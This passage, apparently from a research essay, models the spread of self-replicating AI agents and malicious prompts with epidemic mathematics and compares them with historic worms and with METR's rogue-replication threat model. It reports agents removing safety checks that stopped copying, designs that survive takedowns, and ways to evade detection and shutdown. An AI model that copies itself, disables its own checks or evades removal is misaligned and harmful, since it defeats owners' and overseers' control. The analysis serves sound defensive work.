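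In these runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some of this unevenness arises because assistants infected late had less time to infect others. But even among those infected in roughly the first 30 of more than 50 time steps, 43% infected no one and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

Well-connected assistants weren't noticeably easier to infect. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers eventually caught the instruction, compared with 92% of those with few. Their position mattered because more assistants read what they wrote. How concentrated the transmissions were also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions, compared with 65% to 80% for the other three models.

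These counts are more informative than an assumed number of contacts, but they don't describe real offices. The researchers designed the schedule of who shared files with whom so that outbreaks wouldn't trivially die out or infect everyone. A reproduction number above 1 is therefore partly a result of the design. The samples are also small, with 19 to 30 early infections per model. The highest figure, 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6, includes one assistant that infected 19 others. Without that assistant, it would be about 1.4.

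In the main version of the attack, every infected assistant also had to contact the same outside service, which restored the full instruction in each new file. A company could stop this version by blocking unknown outside addresses. In a separate test with a different model and no such service, the instruction reached a second assistant in the chain in only 30% of runs.

### What applies to agents that copy their own weights

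The measured contact rates apply only to prompt-borne spread, although the threshold rule applies to any kind of copy. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, users rather than the assistant decide who reads its files. An agent that breaks into machines can search for new targets, and each password it steals may give it more. Its contact network can therefore grow during an outbreak, so a map an owner draws beforehand may understate λ.

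Hubs would also be different. In an office of AI assistants, the hub is someone whose files many people read. For an agent that copies its own weights, it might be a server that administrators use to manage many other computers, or a GPU server that provides inference for many copies. Companies usually know which machines these are, so protecting hubs first is more practical than it was in address-book networks.

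Extra contacts may matter less for a self-replicating agent than for a malicious prompt. A widely read file can infect 14 assistants with no further work by the assistant that wrote it, whereas an agent has to break into each machine separately and set up a model there. The Palisade chain took an average of 54 minutes per hop. At that pace, an agent could attack about 53 machines in two days, so being able to reach 10,000 machines instead of 500 would make little difference. Differences in computing speed might then cause more of the variation between copies than differences in the number of contacts.

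The number of contacts matters much more when suitable machines are scarce. If an agent needs a GPU server and can reach only three from where it runs, it can make at most three copies, even if every attempt succeeds. The spread then continues only if those copies can reach other GPU servers.

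## Patching, cleaning and reinfection

An owner can remove a worm and leave the machine just as vulnerable. Rebooting cleared Code Red, for example, but didn't fix the flaw the worm exploited, whereas installing Microsoft's patch did. The removal rate γ counts both actions, since a copy stops spreading either way, but it doesn't show whether the host can be reinfected.

### Reboots and patches in the model

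Let s be the share of hosts that are susceptible and i the share that are infected. Suppose owners clean infected hosts without protecting them at rate c, clean and patch infected hosts at rate p, and patch uninfected hosts at rate m. Then

di/dt = K s i − (c + p) i

ds/dt = −K s i + c i − m s

R0 is K/(c + p), so increasing the reboot rate c lowers it as much as an equal increase in the patching rate p. However, rebooted hosts become susceptible again, as represented by the term c i in the second equation, while patched hosts never do.

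Rebooting achieves little once a worm is common. When almost every vulnerable host carries a copy, a newly rebooted host is hit about K times an hour. For Code Red, K was between 1.6 and 3.3, so the next infection would arrive after 18 to 38 minutes on average. Moore and colleagues report that the worm infected many machines while their owners were still applying the patch. If only one cleaning in five includes a patch and the worm stays common, a host is infected five times on average before it is patched.

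Protection can also prevent an outbreak from starting. If owners have protected a share v of hosts before the worm arrives, that share of a copy's attempts fails, and the copy makes R0(1 − v) new copies in its lifetime. This is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R0

To stop an outbreak from growing, owners have to protect a third of hosts if R0 is 1.5, half if it is 2, and 90% if it is 10. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) gives the same condition as a number of hosts. An outbreak can't grow if fewer than γ/β hosts are susceptible, where β is K divided by the total number of vulnerable hosts.

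The rule assumes that owners protect hosts at random rather than starting with the hubs. It also assumes that protection is complete, but a machine with one flaw patched and another open is still vulnerable to an agent that can exploit either.

### Code Red's repair record

Computer owners had time to protect themselves against Code Red. A security company announced the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The version that infected about 359,000 addresses appeared on 19 July, 23 days after the patch. It was programmed to stop at midnight and was due to restart on 1 August.

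Moore and colleagues measured how many owners used the pause to patch. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they picked 10,000 of the addresses infected on 19 July and checked whether the server there still had the flaw. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage of the expected restart. It was 32% when the worm began to spread again and then climbed to 64%, so many owners evidently patched only after the second outbreak had begun.

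The survey suggests that about 68% of the hosts were still vulnerable on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues had inferred a figure of a little under 40% from the worm's slower growth. The survey's figure is much closer to the number of addresses infected that day, which was 275,000, or 77% of the July count. Owners had therefore probably patched about a third of the machines by then, rather than more than half. But many addresses didn't respond to the survey, and some had probably passed to different computers since July.

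If a copy of the worm lasts a day, stopping it requires patching 97% of hosts, so even 64% was far too low. With that lifetime and K at 1.6, patching 32% of hosts lowers R0 from 38 to 26, and patching 64% lowers it to 14. Moore and colleagues saw no significant change in the activity of Code Red or Code Red II between August and 1 October, when Code Red II shut down as programmed.

Patching also varied widely between countries. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the infected servers that responded in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in Korea and 13% in China. Code Red probed addresses worldwide, so unpatched machines in one country could keep reinfecting rebooted machines in another.

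### A model in which people respond

A constant removal rate can't represent a rush to patch after an outbreak makes the news. Zou and colleagues built a model in which people's response grows with the number of infections. They call it the two-factor model, because it also lets the worm slow down as its own traffic overloads the network. In slightly simplified notation, it is

dI/dt = β S I − γ I

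dQ/dt = μ S J

β = β₀ (1 − I/N)^η

S is the number of susceptible hosts, I the number infected and still spreading the worm, J the number ever infected, and N the total number of hosts. Q is the number of hosts that owners protected before the worm reached them. The constant μ measures how strongly owners react to news of infections, and η measures how strongly congestion slows the worm. Owners protect few uninfected hosts at first, then many as J rises, then fewer as unprotected hosts run out.

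With the values that Zou and colleagues chose, R0 is 16. Unlike the logistic curve, the two-factor model can reproduce the fall in the number of active hosts during the last hours of 19 July. It estimates that Code Red had infected roughly 60% of vulnerable servers online by about 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought it had infected nearly all of them.

Zou and colleagues' model fits the data well, but the fit doesn't show how much people's response contributed. Congestion and patching both bend the curve downwards, and they set the strength of each to match the data. Their evidence for countermeasures is that more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected hosts stopped probing before midnight. But Moore and colleagues report that most hosts stopped in the last hour of the day, when other causes are plausible. The worm read the date from its host, so machines with fast clocks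 would have stopped early, and some office computers were probably switched off for the evening.

In this model, people's response limits the size of an outbreak but can't prevent one. J is close to zero at the start, so μ doesn't affect R0, and a worm above the threshold still spreads. The response also depends on people noticing the outbreak. Code Red defaced websites and made the news within a day, but an AI agent that quietly uses spare computing power might infect many machines before owners elsewhere hear of it.

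### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker shows how long a worm can last when owners don't notice it or don't act. A third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, two months after the worm appeared. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed defenders' logs of infected machines and found that the number of infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had long since abandoned them.

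After the peak, the median country's count fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, a rate that halves it in about a year and a half. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest.

These figures don't give the removal rate, because new infections partly offset cleaning. The count falls at a rate of γ(1 − R). A decline of 0.9% a week could mean that owners cleaned 0.9% of infected machines a week and the worm infected no others. It could also mean that they cleaned 9% a week while R was 0.9. Asghari and colleagues decided against fitting epidemic models, partly because different combinations of values matched the data equally well for some countries. Two North American Internet providers told them that some customers were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines, while others ignored repeated warnings.

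Conficker declined no faster in countries with national clean-up programmes than elsewhere. In these programmes, which ran in several countries including Germany, Japan and Australia, Internet providers warned customers and helped them remove infections. The providers may have considered Conficker a low priority because defenders had already cut the attackers off from the infected machines. In many countries, the number of infected machines fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that people with infected computers replaced them later than most.

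Software piracy and a country's level of technological development explained 78% of the variation in peak infection, after allowing for the share of vulnerable Windows versions. People with unlicensed copies often turned off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates for all users, including those with unlicensed copies, are among the strongest tools available. This seems right, since automatic updates install the patch whether or not the owner reads a warning.

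### WannaCry's sudden stop

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began to spread on 12 May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, as Sophos points out. Each new copy of the worm tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned and continued only if it got no answer. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the researcher Marcus Hutchins describes registering the domain to track infections, before he knew what it did. From then on, new copies that reached the domain shut themselves down, which stopped the worm the same day it began to spread.

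Once WannaCry's kill-switch domain was running, the worm could still break into machines, but the new copies couldn't copy themselves. Copying fidelity fell to almost zero, and so did R, even though no more hosts had been patched. Kryptos Logic, which ran the domain, estimated in *WannaCry* (2017) that the switch stopped 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in the first two weeks. The company thought most of the contacts with the domain by then came from new break-ins on unpatched machines.

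The break-ins continued long after the outbreak was over. Kryptos Logic's end-of-year report on WannaCry counts about 900 million contacts with the domain in just over six months, and at least 100 million a month by the end. These are attempts, and one machine can make many of them. The report also suggests one reason why vulnerable machines didn't run out. Some organisations were setting up new computers from copies of Windows made before the patch, and the worm could reach them before the updates had installed. The share of machines that are protected can therefore fall even if nobody uninstalls a patch.

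Copies of WannaCry checked a web domain before spreading, so registering that domain stopped nearly all of them. Conficker used web domains only to receive instructions, so it kept spreading after defenders took them over. Many owners were slow to patch in both cases, so the difference came from how the worms worked.

Hutchins warned that the switch worked only on that version, and that somebody could remove the check and start again. According to Kryptos Logic, later versions with different domains hardly spread, partly because researchers registered those domains at once. An AI agent might make such a change itself, since the agents in Guan and colleagues' early experiments sometimes removed a safety check that stopped new copies. A built-in stop signal is therefore a less reliable safeguard for software that can rewrite itself.

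### When the attacker isn't tied to one flaw

One patch protects a machine from Code Red, but not from an AI agent that can look for another way in. Suppose there are n flaws that the agent can use, each present on a share f of hosts, and that having one flaw makes a host no more likely to have another. The share of hosts with at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If an agent can exploit ten flaws, each found independently on 5% of hosts, 40% of hosts are vulnerable to it. If every owner patches the same flaw, that share falls only to 37%. If a worm used only that flaw, the same patching would lower the share of hosts vulnerable to it from 5% to zero.

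The effect on spread is just as small. If R is proportional to the number of open hosts and starts at 2, patching one flaw lowers it to 1.85. Owners would have to patch six of the ten flaws to bring R below 1.

However, flaws may cluster on neglected machines, because an owner who ignores one update probably ignores others. Ten flaws may then affect far fewer than 40% of hosts. Asghari and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared Conficker with GameoverZeus, a more recent and more dangerous botnet. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus over six weeks also appeared in the Conficker logs. The overlap fell to 6% when they compared addresses day by day to reduce the error from changing addresses, though shared addresses may still inflate that figure. Even 6% is surprisingly large, because both botnets infected only a small percentage of broadband customers.

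The table shows what clustering does to the calculation. Each flaw is on 5% of all hosts in every row.

| Where the ten flaws are | Open hosts | After everyone patches one flaw | After everyone patches five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread independently over all hosts | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Only on a neglected tenth of hosts, each on half of them | 10% | 10% | 9.7% |
| All on the same 5% of hosts | 5% | 5% | 5% |

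The objection is right that the pool is smaller when flaws cluster, by a factor of four to eight. But clustering also makes individual patches even less useful, because a neglected machine nearly always has another flaw. Automatic updates, replacement or disconnection would do much more for these machines than a campaign to fix any one flaw.

The number of usable flaws also grows as researchers publish new ones. Guan and colleagues tested agents on flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave them published information about those flaws. The success rate ranged from 13 of 27 on one machine to 15 of 17 on another. One experiment on three deliberately vulnerable machines is weak evidence about the average new flaw, but it does show that n can grow without any change to the model.

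### Patching and exploitation times in 2025

The number of flaws open on a typical machine depends on how quickly new ones appear and how long each stays open. Recent figures for both are discouraging. Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations and tracks flaws that an official US list identifies as known to be exploited by attackers. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median presumably excludes flaws that nobody fixed, in which case the typical flaw stayed open for longer than the median suggests.

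*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), from the company that supplied the patching data, describes defenders who are working harder than ever and still falling behind. One reason is that they have more to fix. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier.

Attackers have become faster as well. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, based on investigations by its security company Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw is now minus seven days, so attackers start, on average, about a week before the patch is available. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, and a few exploited months before a patch could lower it considerably.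 Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 | Likely effect on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-exploited flaws fully fixed | 38% (2024) | 26% | Raises it |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days (2024) | 43 days | Raises it |
| Serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation | 71 (2024) | 146 | Raises it |
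| Mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days | Raises it |
| Median time before victims detect an intruder | 146 days (2015), 11 days (2024) | 14 days | Lower than in 2015, higher than in 2024 |

Suppose the 5% figure in the ten-flaw example applied when a fix took 32 days. If a fix takes 43 days, each flaw is open on about 6.7% of hosts at any time, and the share of hosts with at least one open flaw rises from 40% to 50%. If there are also 15 flaws instead of ten, the share rises to 65%. R would then be about 60% higher than in the original example, although the agent hadn't improved. The increase would be smaller if flaws cluster on the same hosts.

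The last row of the table, which SecurityWeek reports from Mandiant's data, is a rough guide to how long a copy might survive. If a copy makes attempts at a steady rate until its host's owner finds it, an increase from 11 days to 14 raises R by about a quarter. The fall from 146 days in 2015 to 14 would have lowered R by 90%. These figures measure how long victims took to detect mostly human attackers, and removal can take longer. But an AI agent that runs a large model might be easier to notice than a person who logs in occasionally.

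AI could change these figures in either direction. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the patching data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so the number of known flaws has probably risen faster since. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders use similar agents to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks, but add that owners must also be able to check and install the fixes quickly. As an example of the problem, the Center for Internet Security says that some programmes that collect reports of flaws, including one run by the software project cURL, closed because of a backlog.

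AI-assisted patching lowers R only if it shortens repair times enough to outweigh the extra flaws found by AI-assisted discovery. In the example, if the number of flaws rose by 50%, the time to a fix would have to fall from 32 days to about 21 to keep the share of open hosts unchanged, but in 2025 the time to a fix rose.

### Removal that needs no patch

Owners and network operators can also stop a copy from spreading without fixing the flaw it used. During the Code Red outbreak, some Internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers and quickly notified those whose machines were spreading the worm. In Moore and colleagues' survey, only 0.4% of the addresses at one large German provider still had a visibly vulnerable server, and 81% didn't respond. At two American cable networks, 44% were visibly vulnerable. Blocking may explain part of the difference, though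 the German customers' changing addresses probably contributed. Blocking can protect thousands of machines at once, but it cuts off customers who have a good reason to run a web server, and unpatched machines are exposed again when it ends.

Patching may not help at all against an agent that uses stolen logins, because a fully patched machine is still susceptible if the agent knows its password. Google Cloud describes attackers who collect long-lived login tokens and steal access keys from software suppliers, then use them to enter the suppliers' customers' systems. But changing one shared password can protect many machines at once. Suppose that, in addition to the ten flaws, a stolen administrator password opens 30% of hosts. The share of open hosts is then 58%. Patching one flaw everywhere lowers it to 56%, while changing the password instead lowers it to 40%.

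Takedowns, in which defenders seize or switch off something a worm relies on, lower R only if copies need that thing to spread. The Conficker Working Group (2010) considered its effort to block the worm's domains very successful because it largely prevented the author from updating infected machines. But blocking the domains couldn't lower R, because the worm didn't need them to spread. An AI agent may depend on more outside services than Conficker did, such as a commercial model, a site it downloads weights from, or a shared inference server. Switching one of these off would stop every copy that had no substitute. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to avoid this weakness by letting copies switch to another infected GPU server if one disappears.

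They also say that surviving copies can retake machines that owners have cleaned. Nobody cleaned any machines during the main runs, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. The risk is greatest when staff clean machines one at a time without blocking the route the copies used to get in. If copies can retake a machine faster than staff can clean the next one, the number of infected machines never falls. Disconnecting the whole network and cleaning every machine before reconnecting any of them avoids this, unless staff miss a copy, as Guan and colleagues did in one run.

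## Speed of spread against speed of response

Cleanup stops a worm only if it keeps pace with the spread, and two worms with the same R can leave very different amounts of time for it. Suppose two worms have an R of 2, but their generation times (from the start of one copy to the start of the copies it makes) are an hour and a week. Growing from one copy to about a thousand takes ten generations, which is ten hours for the first worm and ten weeks for the second.

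The fast worm can start in the evening and reach a thousand hosts before staff arrive for work. The slow one takes more than two months to get that far, which gives defenders time to respond if someone notices it. But its copies need about a week to reproduce, so it can have an R of 2 only if many of them survive that long. A slow worm that keeps growing must therefore be running on machines that nobody checks often.

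The doubling time is how long the number of infected hosts takes to double while susceptible hosts are plentiful. If every copy makes its R new copies exactly one generation time T after it starts, then

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

The doubling time is T at R = 2 but more than 7T at R = 1.1, so even a worm with a short generation time grows slowly if R is barely above 1.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 hosts in total.

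The same paper gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, although the growth rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted implies 23. Most of the gap seems to arise because 37 minutes is the average time each host took to infect one other, at 1.6 infections an hour. Newly infected hosts also spread the worm, so the total doubles in only 69% of that time (ln 2 is about 0.69), or about 26 minutes. The same calculation gives about 6 seconds for Slammer, whose hosts each infected about seven others a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds.

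Code Red had to wait for a reply from each machine it probed. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so the main limit was how fast a host's connection could send packets. Early in the outbreak the average host sent about 4,000 packets a second, compared with about 11 for Code Red. Within three minutes the copies were competing for bandwidth, and growth slowed.

Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick for a human response. The blocks relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every susceptible host. Blocking was also unusually easy, because the traffic was easy to recognise and few important services used the same port.

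Slammer's speed also made it impossible to miss. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, describes failures of cash machines and of an emergency call centre's terminals. It attributes most of the disruption to infected machines flooding their own sites' connections. Moore and colleagues think defenders would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes.

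They also predicted that an equally fast worm could infect a pool of 20,000 hosts in under an hour. Earlier worms had been too slow to threaten such small groups of machines. The prediction held a year later, when the Witty worm infected most of the 12,000 hosts vulnerable to it in 45 minutes.

### How fast a defence has to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, a paper from the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to find what it would take to contain a worm like Code Red. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable hosts, with each infected host probing 10 random addresses a second. A worm that happens to find vulnerable hosts quickly at the start spreads much faster than average, so they ran each scenario at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95% of runs stayed below. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of hosts on average, but the 95% level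 was 80%.

The study compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks traffic from each infected host once the system detects it. Content filtering blocks the worm's traffic from every host, using a signature taken from the first infection. The reaction time includes the time needed to detect the worm, inform all participants, and switch on the block.

With every host on the Internet taking part, blacklisting held infections to 1% of hosts over 24 hours only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Content filtering achieved the same result with a reaction time of up to two hours.

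The 20-minute limit is the reaction time at which R = 1. At 10 probes a second, an infected host finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes, so a host that is cut off sooner infects fewer than one other on average. Blocking a copy stops its spread just as cleaning does, so the reaction time replaces 1/γ in R0 = K/γ, and halving it halves R. In the real outbreak, Code Red's hosts seem to have spread the worm at about half the simulated rate, so defenders would probably have had closer to 37 minutes.

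R stays unchanged until content filtering starts, then drops to zero for every copy at once. Defenders can respond more slowly with content filtering than with blacklisting, because they have to recognise the worm only once instead of finding every infected host.

Defenders have less time to react to faster worms, whether they use blacklisting or filtering. If a worm probes 100 addresses a second, they must react within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering to hold infections to 10% of hosts. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering has to start within 2 minutes.

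Because universal filtering is unrealistic, Moore and colleagues repeated the simulations with only some networks filtering, using a map of the Internet from July 2001. They assumed the original, slower worm and a two-hour reaction time. The worm still reached more than 25% of hosts when the customers of 75% of the Internet's separately run networks filtered their traffic. Filtering inside the 40 largest providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic passes through them.

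Filtering by the 100 largest internet providers couldn't stop a worm that made 100 probes a second from infecting 18% of hosts, however quickly the providers reacted. They covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. But without filtering, each infected host would find about 28 victims an hour at that speed, so it would still infect seven or eight a day through the 1.1% of paths the providers didn't cover.

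The paper concludes that containment has to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly all Internet paths, and that building such a system would be "very challenging". Containing Slammer would have been harder still, because blacklisting would have had to cut off each infected host within about 9 seconds to hold the worm below the threshold.

### What sets an AI agent's pace

Slammer repeated one fixed action, but an AI agent has to run its model many times for each target. Guan and colleagues' worm made several separate calls to the model for each decision, and hundreds for each target. Generating 300 answers would take Anthropic's linked TV boxes more than two and a half days, the 13-year-old server nearly five hours, and the games console less than 50 minutes. These times leave out reading the prompts, and assume that each machine's model could do the work.

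The weights also take time to send. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer time is

432,000 megabits / 100 megabits per second = 4,320 seconds = 72 minutes

Slammer's packet would take about 32 millionths of a second over the same connection. The weights are more than 130 million times larger.

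This transfer time depends on the connection speed and the number of bits used to store each weight. Palisade's chain used a 27-billion-parameter model and averaged 54 minutes per hop, including the break-in and setup. So its machines either had connections faster than 100 megabits a second or stored the weights in fewer bits. At a gigabit a second, the transfer takes about 7 minutes.

Some agents can copy themselves without sending any model weights. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which are defined by a few text files and use an outside model for reasoning. Copying the files takes a moment, but every copy depends on outside services, and a provider that recognises the copies can cut off many at once. The replicators that Zhou and Freeman describe would carry their own weights, so they would spread more slowly but have no central point that anyone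 could shut off.

### AI agents and worms compared

Palisade's figure of 54 minutes per generation comes from a chain in which every attempt succeeded, but the model succeeded in only 33% of runs on the first target. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a copy with plenty of similar targets would make a new copy about every 2.7 hours on average.

Guan's worm took about five days to reach half of its test network. Its growth was roughly linear, so the experiment gives no doubling time. The longest line of copies averaged 5.1 generations in a seven-day run, so the average generation time in that line was at most about 33 hours.

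Anthropic's "doubling time of days" is a projection for small models on household devices. The table uses three days as an example.

| Case | Time for one copy to make another | Time to grow a thousandfold without removal |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 9 seconds | 1 minute |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 4 hours |
| Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model, with plenty of similar targets | 2.7 hours | 19 hours |
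| Household devices, doubling every three days | 4.3 days | 1 month |

The middle column also gives the longest average time owners can take to remove a copy while keeping R at or below 1. The last column assumes steady exponential growth, which none of the AI experiments has shown. An agent on the open Internet would probably be slower than the Palisade row suggests, because it would have to search for suitable machines and most would be better protected.

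### Whether slowness makes AI agents containable

Defenders have more time to coordinate a response when a replicator spreads slowly. If they take a week to recognise an outbreak and block it everywhere, a replicator that doubles every three days will have grown only about fivefold. One spreading at the Palisade rate would have run out of susceptible hosts long before then.

Defences have also improved since Slammer. *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that individual hackers regularly launched large worm attacks between 1998 and 2005. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. The experts in Live Science argue that monitored companies can also look for large transfers of weights.

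A slow replicator can still be above the threshold, because R depends on how the time to make a copy compares with the time to removal. Victims in Mandiant's 2025 investigations took a median of 14 days to detect an intruder. If owners took that long to remove an AI agent, it could stay above the threshold by making slightly more than one copy every 14 days.

A fast typical response may not help much either, because R depends on the average time a copy survives. Suppose owners clean nine hosts in ten within an hour but leave the tenth for 14 days. The average copy then lasts about 35 hours and, at the Palisade rate, makes about 13 new ones, nearly all of which come from the neglected hosts.

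Household devices fit this pattern well. Few people would notice a slow TV box within four days, so even a replicator that doubles every three days could stay above the threshold on these devices. It might also escape detection by network telescopes, which caught Code Red and Witty because those worms sent huge numbers of probes to unused addresses. An agent that tries a few chosen machines a day would rarely probe an unused address.

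Recognising copies by a shared signature could be harder too. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if every copy of a worm looks different, content filtering works no better than blacklisting, so defenders must recognise each copy separately. An AI agent that devises a separate attack for each target could create the same problem. Its copies would still share a model and a harness, though, and the consistent traces that Guan and colleagues found suggest that defenders could recognise these shared components instead.

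The time available to respond is also likely to shrink. The 122-billion-parameter model in the Palisade tests takes about 2 hours 40 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. The 27-billion-parameter model that outperformed it takes 72 minutes, and a 9-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take 6 minutes. No model that small has completed the whole copying process, but Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level in their simplified test by the end of 2026. Faster inference would shorten the rest of each attempt.

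Even with these improvements, an AI agent that carries its own weights is unlikely to spread as fast as Slammer, since it still has to transfer gigabytes and work out how to enter each machine. A more plausible limit for the next few years is Code Red's pace, at which each copy makes another in about half an hour. That would still be too fast for people to respond host by host.

For now, AI replicators are probably slow enough to contain on networks where someone is watching and can disconnect machines quickly. Their slowness offers much less protection on devices that nobody monitors. If agents reach Code Red's pace, defenders will need automatic responses even on well-run networks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. Such agents could respond in minutes, but they would lower R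 only on machines whose owners let them in, and owners who ignore their devices are the least likely to do that.

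## Copies that pay for their own computing

Patching and cleaning don't stop an agent that rents its servers. The cloud provider sees it as a customer, and providers have little reason to inspect customers who pay on time. Models of worm spread don't include renting, because worms run on their victims' computers without paying.

### METR's rogue replication model

In its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated rogue replication, in which agents gather resources and evade shutdown, as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover. The other was AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

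The process starts with a model that runs outside its developer's control, perhaps because someone leaked or stole its weights. The model makes money and spends it on more computing power. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* gives freelance work and cybercrime as examples of ways to make the money. The model then sets up copies of itself on the new computers, and each copy repeats the cycle. All of them have to evade fraud investigators and the police.

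METR expected this last requirement to demand far more reliability than agents had. It rates an agent by the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this was 2 hours 42 minutes. A deliberately aggressive projection reached about 13 hours by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication. It also pointed out that agents do worse in messy real situations than in tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

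That assessment covered only the following six months. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, 2 hours 42 minutes grows to about 22 hours in a year, so by late 2026 the trend would have passed the level METR found reassuring. The 2025 assessment is therefore no longer good evidence that agents can't support themselves, though the trend doesn't show that they now can, because METR never said that 20 hours would be enough.

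METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An agent that went rogue on its developer's own servers would not have to rent computing or find customers to pay for it, which is a good reason to worry about that case sooner.

### A reproduction number in money

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give two conditions for agents that fund themselves. An agent breaks even if its expected income covers its costs, including inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A line of copies persists if new copies start faster than others can take them down. Both conditions fit into one formula:

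R = (income − running cost) × lifetime / cost of starting another copy

Income and running cost are per day, and lifetime is the average number of days before shutdown. The condition for persistence is the same as R being above 1. An agent that only breaks even has an R of zero, because it can keep paying its rent but never has money left over for a copy.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works.

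| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Income | $40 a day |
| Running cost | $24 a day |
| Average time before shutdown | 30 days |
| Cost of starting another copy | $240 |

The starting cost includes the cost of failed attempts and enough money to keep the new copy running until it earns its own. Each copy has a surplus of $16 a day, or $480 over its lifetime, which pays for two more copies, so R is 2. The population doubles about every three weeks and takes about nine months to grow from one copy to 10,000.

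R is very sensitive to income. If income falls by a fifth, to $32 a day, the surplus halves and R falls from 2 to 1. By contrast, a worm's R would fall by only a fifth if its success rate fell by a fifth. A moderate change in wages or computing prices could therefore push these agents' R above or below 1.

The formula somewhat overestimates R, because an agent can't buy half a copy. In the example, saving $240 takes 15 days. If shutdowns happen at random, 39% of copies don't last that long, and if their savings disappear with them, R is about 1.5 instead of 2. Copies that share one wallet avoid this loss. But Qu and colleagues point out that a shared wallet is a central point of control, since the developer who set it up can withdraw the money.

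Most quantities in worm models have a counterpart here.

| Worm | Agent that pays its way |
|---|---|
| Susceptible hosts | Customers with work to offer, or victims with money to steal |
| Reach | Computing providers whose identity and payment checks a copy can pass |
| Success per attempt | Share of attempts to rent a machine that lead to a working copy |
| Removal | Account closure or loss of funds |
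| Generation time | Time needed to earn the price of another copy |

Identity checks keep the agent from using some providers and raise the cost of starting a copy at the others. If half of all attempts fail and the agent loses its money each time, that cost doubles to $480 and R falls to 1.

### What agents can earn

Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. An agent with that income and running cost would earn about $29 a day, spend about $24, and have less than $5 left. With the other values in the example, R would be about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different systems and the income figure covers a single week, reported on LinkedIn.

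Other evidence from 2025 was less favourable. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, leading agents successfully completed about 2.5% of the work. Agents have improved since, so that figure is probably out of date. A bigger problem is that, according to Qu and colleagues, no comprehensive benchmark measures income and costs together, so it's hard to tell whether agents earn any surplus.

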